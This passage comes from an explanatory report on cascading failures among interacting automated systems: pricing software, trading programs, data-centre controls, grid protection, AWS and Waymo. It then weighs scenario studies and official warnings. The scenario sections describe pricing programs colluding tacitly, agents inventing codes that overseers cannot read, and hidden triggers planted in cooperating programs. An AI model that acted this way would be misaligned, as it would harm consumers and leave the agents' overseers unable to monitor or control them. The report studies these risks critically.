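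That calculation doesn't mean that every touch of the brakes causes a jam, because a car can amplify slow changes in speed and smooth out quick ones, or the reverse. In an earlier study of a 2015 electric car, Gunter and colleagues also found instability, but some disturbances still faded along a moderately long line of cars.

Vicente Milanés and Steven Shladover had observed the effect directly in tests published in 2014. They drove four cars in a line, first with the manufacturer's cruise control and then with a version in which the cars also exchanged messages by radio. Changes in speed grew from car to car with the manufacturer's system, but the line was smooth and stable when the cars exchanged messages. The messages let a car react to what those ahead were doing without waiting for the gap in front of it to change. In Traffic-R1's simulation, by contrast, the traffic signals' messages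 made little difference to ordinary traffic.

These tests give unusually direct support to the unpredictability claim. Each car kept a safe distance as its makers intended, but the line of cars amplified disturbances, which a single-car test would not reveal. An engineer who looked for the effect could still predict it, because string stability is a standard idea in vehicle control.

The effect on everyday traffic is less certain. Most lines of cars mix different makes with human drivers, who also make traffic unstable. In a Japanese experiment published in 2008, a stop-and-go wave formed without any obstacle when 22 people tried to drive at a steady speed around a 230-metre circular track. To find out whether cruise control makes motorway traffic worse, researchers would have to compare it with the drivers it replaces.

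### German petrol stations

There is no public list of the German petrol stations that let software set their prices, or of the machines that follow TenneT's table. But German stations have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013, so the economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu could search the data for the point when a station's pricing began to look automated.

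To identify stations that had adopted pricing software, they measured how often a station changed its price in a day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. If at least two of these measures shifted sharply within a few weeks of each other, they classed the station as an adopter. Many such shifts occurred in 2017, when the software became widely available.

Comparing these stations with the rest would not be enough, because a station might buy software when its profits were about to rise anyway. The researchers therefore used the big brands' decisions. When a brand's head office promotes software across the country, a station becomes more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to local conditions. If margins rise at those stations, the software is a more likely cause.

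Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In the first version of the study, from 2020, the average rise at those stations was about 9%. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't rise when one adopted, but rose by about 28% when both did. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024 confirmed the pattern and found that in places with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted.

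German fuel stations with no local rivals gained nothing from adopting pricing software, so the software probably did not raise margins elsewhere just by forecasting demand better or cutting costs. The increase seems to come from the interaction between programs. Pricing programs behave similarly in laboratory experiments, and the effect took time to appear in both settings. In German markets with two stations, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the software.

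The researchers suggest that the programs had learned to avoid competing. A year's delay fits that explanation, but it would also fit managers gradually learning to trust the software with higher prices. Software can also raise prices without learning anything. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, economists who study online retailers, have shown that a program can do this just by matching a rival's price cuts quickly and reliably, since the rival then has little to gain from cutting. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from prices alone. They would also need access to the programs and a record of who changed the settings.

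Drivers pay the higher price whether the two programs discovered a joint strategy or just match each other's prices quickly. The distinction matters for the claims about AI because a jointly discovered strategy would be a small case of problem-solving by the pair, while fast price-matching would be a fixed rule that raises prices as a side effect.

### Ultrafast price jumps

Share prices can move too fast for any person to react. In 2013 the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues published a count of such movements on American exchanges between January 2006 and February 2011. They counted a crash or spike when a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than a second and a half. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market.

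Johnson and colleagues found that the mix of large and small price jumps changed when the jumps lasted less than about one second. Extreme jumps became more common than the slower ones would suggest. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that the king is in danger. They interpreted the change as the start of an all-machine market, an "ecology" in which crowds of trading programs with similar strategies act at the same moment. The jumps also became more frequent around the financial crisis of 2008.

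The count is good evidence that such jumps occurred, but the "ecology" is an interpretation. The data showed trades and prices, not which programs placed the orders or why. Ten falling prices in a few milliseconds could come from ten programs reacting to one another, or from one large order. If someone wants to sell 50,000 shares immediately and the best offer to buy covers only 2,000, the exchange fills the rest from the next-best offers at lower and lower prices, and the resulting record can look exactly like a crash.

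Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon examined these small crashes in the four most volatile months of the same period, and in 2012 attributed them mainly to market rules. American shares trade on many exchanges, and the rules allow a type of order that takes successive offers on one exchange without waiting for better prices deeper in the queue on others. In 2018 Tobias Braun and colleagues found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the ultrafast events they studied. Such orders are more common in a crisis, which could also explain the increase around 2008.

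So most of these events probably did not involve programs reacting to one another, and the total of 18,520 greatly overstates the number that could have. No single order dominated in up to 40% of the events. Some of those may have involved programs reacting to one another, but the number can't be determined from the price record. Even if all of them did, "ecology" would describe competition and crowding, which require neither a shared purpose nor an ability to solve problems.

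Trading records that identify the type of trader show more clearly how trading programs interact. In 2018, Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied extreme price movements over ten-second periods, using Nasdaq records that marked which trades involved high-frequency firms, whose programs trade in fractions of a second. When a single share moved sharply, these firms on average traded against the movement, which helped to absorb it. When several shares moved sharply at the same time, the firms traded with the movement more than against it. The study found little evidence that the firms had started the extreme movements. But a test on one share at a time would have missed that their programs stopped helping when many prices moved together, as prices did on a far larger scale in the Flash Crash of 2010.

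## Investigated failures

Price records alone could not show which trading programs had reacted to which in the ultrafast jumps. After a large failure, investigators can obtain private records from the firms involved and ask staff why they acted as they did.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5 to 6% in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a reconstruction that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

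The fall began in the E-mini, a contract that investors use to bet on the S&P 500 share index or insure against a drop in it. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with investors nervous about European government debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

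High-frequency firms were probably among the first buyers. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 they had built up. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, although few buyers who would hold the contracts had entered the market.

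A simplified calculation shows the risk in that rule. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and the only other volume comes from the contracts the program sells. If each of those changes hands once, the program settles at about 990 sales a minute. If fast traders resell each one until it has changed hands eight times, the program settles at about 3,200. If each changes hands twelve times, the same rule makes the program's sales grow every minute without limit.

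The E-mini fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. Traders who profit from price gaps bought cheap E-minis and sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that follows the same index. This carried the fall into the share market. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 E-minis, passing many back and forth, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

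At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts during the recovery, so its sales alone can't explain the crash.

A second crisis then began in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, and these systems stopped at different moments around 2:45. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes interviews that Berman and his SEC colleagues held with the firms, whose staff could not tell whether prices were really moving so fast or their data was wrong. Stopping was sensible for each firm in either case, but together the firms removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders met only placeholder quotes, which market makers posted far from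 the real price to satisfy a rule requiring them to always quote a price. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some at a cent and some at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00.

No machine broke down in this chain, but researchers still disagree about the cause, including whether the fastest traders behaved unusually. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared 6 May with the three days before it, using records linking every E-mini trade to an account. They found that the purchases and sales of the 16 most active high-frequency accounts followed price changes in the same way during the crash as before. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The fastest programs apparently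 traded as usual while one seller was unusually large and other buyers were scarce.

A manipulator may also have contributed, which would make this a weaker example of harm without malice. In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, of misleading others by placing orders he meant to cancel. Sarao later admitted creating artificial prices on several days, including 6 May 2010, and contributing to an extreme order imbalance. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

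Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They analysed the E-mini's waiting orders to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They concede that some program might have been reading those distant orders. His admission doesn't contradict their result, because he could have added to the imbalance without causing the crash.

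Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer suggestive evidence that the traders who normally link one market's prices to another's stopped doing so. The large seller then had to rely on the buyers in a single market. In the regulators' account, those same traders spread the fall to shares. Both accounts could be right about different moments, since a link between markets can both pass on a shock and bring in buyers to absorb it.

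It is also uncertain what ended the crash. The five-second halt is the obvious candidate, but Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public reports of SPY trades were increasingly delayed as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. They call this evidence preliminary. Berman's interviews weaken this explanation somewhat, because most firms quoting prices for individual shares used direct feeds from the exchanges and were not much affected by delays in the public feed.

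### Data centres that left the grid together

At about 7:00 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment switched the line off and then, as designed, tried three times from each end to switch it back on. The fault was permanent, so the attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

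Data centres switch to batteries during voltage dips, and many return to the grid moments later. Some also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, move to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. During a series of dips in Virginia, about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, all of it from data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid standards, traced most of this loss to the counters in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts left at that moment. Data Center Dynamics put the number of sites at 60 in *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*.

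The outcome depended on two timers that different organisations had set. If every dip from the third onward had come 45 seconds later, no three dips would have fallen within one minute, and a typical counter would not have moved its site to backup power. The lightning arrester was faulty, but the grid's protection cleared every short circuit correctly. The data centres' controls also kept the computers running, as their owners wanted.

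A sudden loss of demand leaves power stations producing too much electricity. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and the voltage rose to 7% above normal. Neither rise was dangerous. Operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting equipment that raises it, and the frequency settled within about four minutes. Most of the lost demand stayed off the grid for hours.

Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for a loss of demand on this scale. NERC (2026) later acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted such losses. It sent the industry recommendations in September 2025 and a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, in May 2026. The alert lists seven "essential actions", such as collecting data centres' protection settings and installing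 fault recorders. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August 2026 but faced no penalty for taking none of the actions.

A similar but larger event began less than two weeks before that deadline, at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Badly tightened bolts had apparently let the joint overheat. According to preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), the protection equipment again worked as designed. Twenty-four seconds after the line first opened, 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand moved to backup power. Another 1,099 megawatts followed 67 seconds later. Total demand on the regional grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, and the frequency reached 60.092 hertz. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half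 an hour.

PJM, the regional grid operator, attributes the second wave to the high voltage left by the first. That would make the event a small cascade, in which some sites reacted to the departure of others. However, the last automatic attempt to switch the line back on came only ten seconds before the second wave, so another voltage dip may have contributed.

The loss in 2024 surprised planners, but the pattern was familiar by 2026 because about 1,500 megawatts had also disconnected in February 2025. NERC's mandatory standards still did not cover data centres at the time of the 2026 event, although the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC six days earlier to submit the first standards that would by 31 December 2026. These will not specify the voltage disturbances that a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting, a requirement PJM expects in 2027.

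### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Rising voltage did far more damage in Spain and Portugal, where it caused power stations to disconnect. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated the failure for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the final seconds before the blackout.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
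| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants in Granada disconnect, removing 355 megawatts. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts. |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts. |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the Iberian grid loses step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected. |

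The plants that disconnected in the first three losses had been supplying about 2,000 megawatts. That was less than a tenth of the demand Spain lost, which Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts at 25,638 megawatts.

The cascade depended on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and the plants had been absorbing some, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants still connected. Their protection systems then disconnected them too, to prevent equipment damage.

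The conditions for this had built up over the morning. Voltage began to vary noticeably from 10:30, and the grid then oscillated several times. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by following an agreed procedure, but this also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. Because voltage had been low during the oscillations, operators had also disconnected some of their shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. They switched the reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and operators could not connect the rest in time.

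Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A solar farm that absorbs 20 units while producing 200 megawatts absorbs only 10 after it cuts production to 100, even if the grid needs it to absorb more. When owners changed their output quickly, the voltage could change abruptly.

An emergency system then disconnected customers automatically. This helps when a grid is short of power, but it could not stop a blackout that began with excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. The cascade ended only when the whole mainland grid of both countries had collapsed. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

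In this blackout, some conventional power stations did not provide the voltage control that the rules required, and many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. But the fixed-proportion plants were following their design, and the procedure against oscillations achieved its purpose. ENTSO-E attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. It was the first in Europe to spread through excessive voltage, so operators had no earlier case to learn from.

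### The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025

Unlike the Iberian grid, which had no single owner, the system that failed in October 2025 belonged entirely to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other businesses. AWS engineers still missed a dangerous combination.

The failure began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for translating names into numerical addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to list. Three identical programs called Enactors put the plans into effect, working independently in case one fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two Enactors interfered with each other, again in Northern Virginia, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October.

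1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then began to apply it. Unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
4. The second Enactor was clearing away plans much older than its own, and deleted the one that the slow Enactor had just applied. The main address list was now empty.

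The deletion also prevented any Enactor from updating the records, so people had to repair them. Engineers found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

AWS calls this a latent defect. Each step makes sense alone, since an Enactor should check its plan before starting and clear away old plans afterwards. The defect was the assumption that nothing important would change between the check and the update. Running three Enactors protected DynamoDB against the loss of one, but also allowed two to interfere with each other.

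Restoring the addresses did not end the outage, because the recovery overloaded other automated systems. AWS rents out virtual computers that run on physical servers. Its management software can start new virtual computers on a server only while it holds a short-lived "lease" on that server, which it must regularly renew. Many leases had expired while the database was unavailable. When the database returned, the software tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting the management computers, which cleared the queue by 5:28.

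New virtual computers could then start, but their network settings arrived late. Another system was already checking whether they worked, and it repeatedly removed healthy equipment from service and put it back. This extra work slowed its checks, and the delays caused automatic controls to take more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched those controls off and brought the healthy equipment back. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began and almost 12 hours after engineers had fixed the original problem.

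### Driverless cars in San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that a choice is safe. So many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to congestion in some streets.

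A queue like this can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Ten staff who each answer one request a minute can keep up with nine requests a minute. If twelve arrive each minute, the queue grows by two a minute, and after an hour a new request has to wait 12 minutes.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the requests had worked in smaller power cuts. As the outage continued, the company suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation.

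The evidence for this event is weaker than for the others because it comes from Waymo, the company involved. Waymo gave no clock times and did not say how many cars had stopped or for how long. It blamed the city's gridlock mainly on the power cut and the disabled traffic lights, which is plausible because police had to direct traffic by hand.

### The events compared

| Event | Automated systems | Coupling | Faulty part | Sectors in the chain | Machine learning | What ended it |
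|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Selling program, high-frequency traders, firms' safety stops | Shared prices and trading volume | None found, though a manipulator may have contributed | Finance | Unknown | Probably a five-second halt, then returning buyers |
| Virginia, 2024 | Line switches, data-centre backup controls | Shared grid voltage | Lightning arrester | Power and computing | None reported | Operators lowered the voltage; staff reconnected sites |
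| Virginia, 2026 | The same kinds | Shared grid voltage | Badly tightened bolts | Power and computing | None reported | Operators cut generation and lowered the voltage |
| Iberia, 2025 | Plant voltage controls and protection | Shared grid voltage | Some plants' settings | Power | None reported | Total collapse, then restoration |
| AWS, 2025 | Address updaters, server managers, health checks | Shared records and computers | Software defect | Computing | None reported | Engineers' manual repairs |
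| San Francisco, 2025 | Traffic lights, driverless cars | Shared roads and human staff | Power supply | Power and road traffic | Central to the cars' driving | Waymo withdrew its cars |

The Iberian blackout and the AWS outage disrupted people in many sectors, but the reactions that caused each of them stayed within a single sector. In San Francisco, the power failure disrupted the roads, but the disruption on the roads did not affect the power supply. The Virginia events were the only ones in which controllers in two sectors affected each other, because the data centres' response changed the grid's voltage and frequency. None of these failures linked four sectors, as the one in the imagined city did.

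The 2024 loss in Virginia supports the unpredictability claim most clearly. It began with an ordinary fault that the grid could handle, but controls that were all working as their owners intended caused a much larger loss, which specialists had not predicted. The Flash Crash is almost as clear an example, except for the uncertainty about Sarao's role. The Iberian blackout supports the claim less strongly because some plants broke the rules. In the AWS case, the defect existed only in the interaction between parts, so whether any single part was faulty depends partly on how "faulty" is defined.

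Machine learning had an obvious role only in San Francisco, where the bottleneck was a queue of requests waiting for people to respond. Trading firms keep their programs secret, so some firms active in 2010 may also have used machine learning. In the six events, the systems never collectively solved a problem that they had failed to solve separately. People had to solve the problems that the designers had not planned for, such as the empty address list.

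### The limits of case reports

Investigators mostly study disasters, so comparisons with harmless days are valuable. Aldrich and colleagues compared the 2010 Flash Crash with 9 August 2011, when the E-mini's exchange handled a record number of messages. Markets were under similar stress on both days, and prices between 2:15 and 3:15 p.m. followed much the same path, except for the sudden plunge and recovery in 2010. Heavy automated trading in a stressed market was therefore not enough to cause a crash.

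Near misses often leave no record. When a data centre switches to backup power and its computers keep running, its owner sees a success. Power Magazine notes that the data centre's own log does not show the resulting strain on the grid as a problem. The grid operator can see that demand has fallen, but without measurements from inside the sites it may not find out which control acted or why. The fault recorders that NERC recommended would help provide those measurements.

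Even where records exist, they may be hard to combine. The SEC needed three months to assemble comparable data from the stock exchanges, which each kept records differently. Berman explains that his colleagues generally analysed trading minute by minute because delays in the data made an exact reconstruction impossible, so they may have missed briefer events. Trading firms explained their decisions in interviews weeks later. The regulators could at least question many competing firms, whereas AWS and Waymo wrote the public accounts of their own failures. Those companies know their systems best, but they choose which details to publish.

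Investigators also cannot rerun a real market crash or grid failure with one part changed, as they could in a simulation. They have to infer what would have happened without a suspected cause, such as the selling program in the Flash Crash. The list of suspected causes can change. Officials added Sarao to their account of the Flash Crash almost five years after it happened.

Hindsight also makes the chain look more obvious than it was. Investors had started two other sales of at least the same size in the previous 12 months, so the large sale at 2:32 stands out as a warning mainly to someone who knows that the market crashed at 2:45. One of the earlier sales came from the same company, which used a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This makes the faster program a likely part of the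 cause, but the comparison covers only two days. To estimate how dangerous such a program was, investigators would need records of many similar sales, including those after which nothing happened.

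## Scenario studies and official warnings

Investigators can start work only after a failure, but researchers who write scenarios can study systems that nobody has built yet by working out step by step how something could go wrong. A scenario describes only a possibility, and its value depends on how much evidence supports each step.

### The Fraunhofer smart grid

In December 2025, Darius and colleagues at the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS published two scenarios, one about welfare payments and one about an electricity grid. They gathered risks from existing research, drew diagrams of how AI agents influence one another, and reasoned about how local interactions could harm a large part of society. They chose the grid because it combines a fast market with physical equipment. Unlike a market crash, which mainly costs money, a blackout can endanger lives.

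Darius and colleagues describe a grid with four levels. In each home, separate programs manage the heating, washing machine, solar panels and battery, and a home energy manager coordinates them to cut the bill. A "virtual power plant" pools many homes and sells their spare capacity. Above that, the national grid operator uses AI to forecast demand, relieve overloaded lines and allocate reserves. At the top, other programs handle trade and frequency between countries. Nearly all of these systems are single-purpose. The two lower levels resemble what companies that control home batteries already do. The upper two are mostly assumption, since people run grid control rooms today, as Darius and colleagues acknowledge.

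The paper describes four patterns of joint behaviour that could emerge on this grid. The first is herding. Trading programs that scan the news for its tone buy power when they find a favourable forecast for renewable energy. Their purchases raise the price slightly, programs that follow trends buy too, and the trade press reports the rise, which attracts more buyers. Eventually some traders take their profits or a power station fails, and the price crashes.

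The example is flawed because a forecast of plentiful wind and sun normally lowers the price of electricity, so a competent program would sell. A trader who buys power for 6 p.m. must use it, store it or sell it by then, which limits how long a bubble can last. Herding could still happen, but its size depends on how strongly the programs respond to a rising price, which the scenario doesn't specify. If every €1 rise triggers purchases that add another 50 cents, an initial rise of €1 grows to €2. If they add 90 cents, it grows to €10. If they add more than €1, the price keeps rising until something else stops it. Darius and colleagues cite a study that found herding in energy markets during several crises. One was the SARS outbreak of 2003, so that herding can hardly have depended on modern AI.

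Tacit collusion, the second pattern, has better support. One bidding program raises its price slightly, a rival's program learns that matching the increase is profitable, and both prices stay high, much as in Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiments. Darius and colleagues add a simulation of companies that charge electric cars, in which learning programs scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has warned of the same danger. The allegations against the American rent-software company RealPage, cited as a real-world example, fit less well because they concern landlords who shared confidential data through a common supplier, rather than programs that separately learned not to compete.

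The third pattern is a chaotic market with three types of trading program. Some follow trends, some trade against them, and some fake the start of a trend to profit from the followers. Darius and colleagues expect bubbles of all sizes to form and burst unpredictably. But programs that trade against trends could steady the market, depending on how many there were and how strongly they reacted. The scenario has a diagram of these influences but no equations, so it can't show whether such a market would be chaotic in the strict sense.

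In the fourth pattern, programs develop a way of communicating that people can't read. This has happened in laboratory experiments where programs learned a task together, shared a reward and had an open channel for messages. The codes are short and efficient, and translations into ordinary language have sometimes added details that weren't in the messages. There is less opportunity for this on real grids, because power companies use message formats with fixed fields and rival companies don't train their software together.

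### The chain to a blackout

Darius and colleagues base their most serious case on this fourth pattern. The table lists each step and the support they cite for it. "Assumed" marks any part of a step for which they cite no test or real event.

| Step | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning agents manage the grid without central coordination | Machine-learning forecasts of demand and renewable output | Forecasting observed elsewhere; agents throughout the grid assumed |
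| 2. The agents invent their own way of communicating | Laboratory experiments | Simulated; use on a working grid assumed |
| 3. People and security software can't interpret the messages | Attempts to translate such codes | Simulated; failure of grid security assumed |
| 4. The agents' coordination becomes efficient but fragile | Research on how failures spread through power networks | Spreading failures observed elsewhere; fragility due to learned codes assumed |
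| 5. An attacker learns the code and sends false signals | Research on false data that passes a grid's usual checks | Simulated for ordinary grid data; assumed for learned codes |
| 6. Cooperation between the agents collapses | Hidden triggers planted in cooperating programs; language models that exhausted a shared resource | Simulated in other settings |
| 7. A blackout spreads to transport and supplies | Ukraine in 2015 and Italy in 2003 | Blackouts observed elsewhere, without such agents |

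The last step in the scenario has the firmest evidence, but that evidence also suggests that attackers may not need the earlier steps. The cyberattack in Ukraine cut power to about 225,000 households without the attackers having to learn a code invented by AI agents. Someone who wanted to cause a blackout would probably choose a simpler method than the one in the scenario.

Step 5 also involves an attacker, so the case is not purely accidental and doesn't fit the unpredictability claim. Darius and colleagues briefly mention that a minor malfunction or unexpected conditions could replace the attacker. A malfunction would mean a part had failed, so only the version with unexpected conditions would show sound parts failing together.

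The scenario is not about a collective mind either. Darius and colleagues use a typology of four kinds of emergent behaviour and write that the highest kind does not currently seem to apply to systems of interacting agents.

### A classification of multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies a much wider range of dangers. It distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail, based on whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

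| Failure | Agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | The agents fail to work together, although all want the same result. |
| Conflict | Different, but partly overlapping | The agents end up with a result that is worse for some and better for none than one they could have reached. |
| Collusion | Different, in a setting where people want competition | The agents cooperate at other people's expense. |

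Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, lack of trust, emergent agency and weak security. The most relevant to infrastructure are network effects and destabilising dynamics, which include shared faults in a common model, feedback loops and chaos. Hammond and colleagues cite mathematical work in which chaotic behaviour becomes normal as more learning agents join a simple game. This work gives the Fraunhofer team's third pattern some theoretical support, although Hammond and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in the most advanced AI systems.

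The three failures fit agents with goals better than most infrastructure. A data centre's voltage-dip counter has no goal it could share with the switches on a power line, so the loss of demand in Virginia in 2024 is hard to classify as any of the three.

Only two of Hammond and colleagues' 13 case studies, pricing at German petrol stations and the Flash Crash of 2010, describe events in working civilian systems. They mention power-grid blackouts only as examples of network failure without AI. They write that the petrol results "strongly suggest" collusion, but this overstates the evidence because fast price-matching could also explain the results. Emergent agency is the only risk factor they discuss without a case study.

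In one of their own experiments, the researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of moving left. In 40 simulated scenes, the two copies failed to clear a path 31 times. Copies without this training failed twice. Each trained copy followed its rule, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. But the researchers deliberately chose conflicting rules, so the 78% failure rate is not an estimate of how often cars on a real road would make this mistake.

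Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent may be better at pursuing its owner's interests at the expense of others. If this is right, better AI would help the vans that miss their departure times because the charging software has no access to the schedule, but it might not help customers of two petrol stations whose owners both profit from high prices.

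### What official bodies have said

The official warning closest to the unpredictability claim comes from AFM, the Dutch markets regulator. In April 2026 it wrote that the behaviours of trading models can amplify one another, "creating outcomes that no single participant can foresee or control", even when every firm follows sound practices. The warning covers self-learning trading programs, which are single-purpose systems, as well as more general agents. The evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. AFM calls its study exploratory, and its example of a feedback loop, the market swing after a false post about tariffs in April 2025, also involved human traders.

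AFM also imagined two versions of the capital markets ten years from now. In the bad one, trading programs constantly retrain on signals such as stress in an executive's voice. They learn that they can profit by withdrawing their offers all at once, which moves prices, although nobody trained them to manipulate anything. Large investors leave the public exchanges, and the combined trading of millions of programs amounts to market abuse, even though each trade looks rational on its own. AFM presents this scenario as an outer limit and writes that neither extreme is realistic.

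*Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June 2026 by Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, was mainly about general-purpose agents. She considered cyberattacks the most immediate risk. On trading, she cited an industry review which found that firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she thought this could change quickly. She warned that if agents respond in similar ways to the same triggers, this herding could make prices more volatile when markets are already under stress. She cited no case in which this had happened. The Bank is studying this risk with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements by running agents based on language models in a simulated market.

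The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes software that only times traffic lights or charges batteries. Its section on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy but not failures that spread through infrastructure. The report warns that AI agents give people less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm, and acknowledges that the evidence for some risks comes only from models, laboratory studies and theory. Its omission of power grids and traffic lights therefore doesn't mean that the experts considered them safe.

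Other official documents also focus on general-purpose agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes failures between different organisations' agents that no single organisation's controls can address. The department has also warned that testing agents one at a time misses risks to critical infrastructure. It quotes Tiberio Caetano of the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." The Virginia data centres illustrate his point, although their backup controls contained no language models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing agents, but leaves the methods for achieving it to further research.

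### The case that existing safeguards are adequate

Bank of England officials had said for years before Breeden's speech that existing rules were enough, according to the Reuters journalist Phoebe Seers in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. A British parliamentary committee thought the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was already testing the risks, as Reuters reported in April in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). By June, Breeden was saying that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that better ones may be needed. This was a cautious change of position, as she did not say that the existing rules had failed.

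Good arguments support the older view. Financial rules generally apply to a firm whatever software it uses, and the AFM still holds firms fully responsible for what their models do. Physical and market safeguards have also worked in several large incidents. A five-second trading halt probably helped end the Flash Crash, and grid operators in Virginia restored the balance within minutes in 2024 and 2026.

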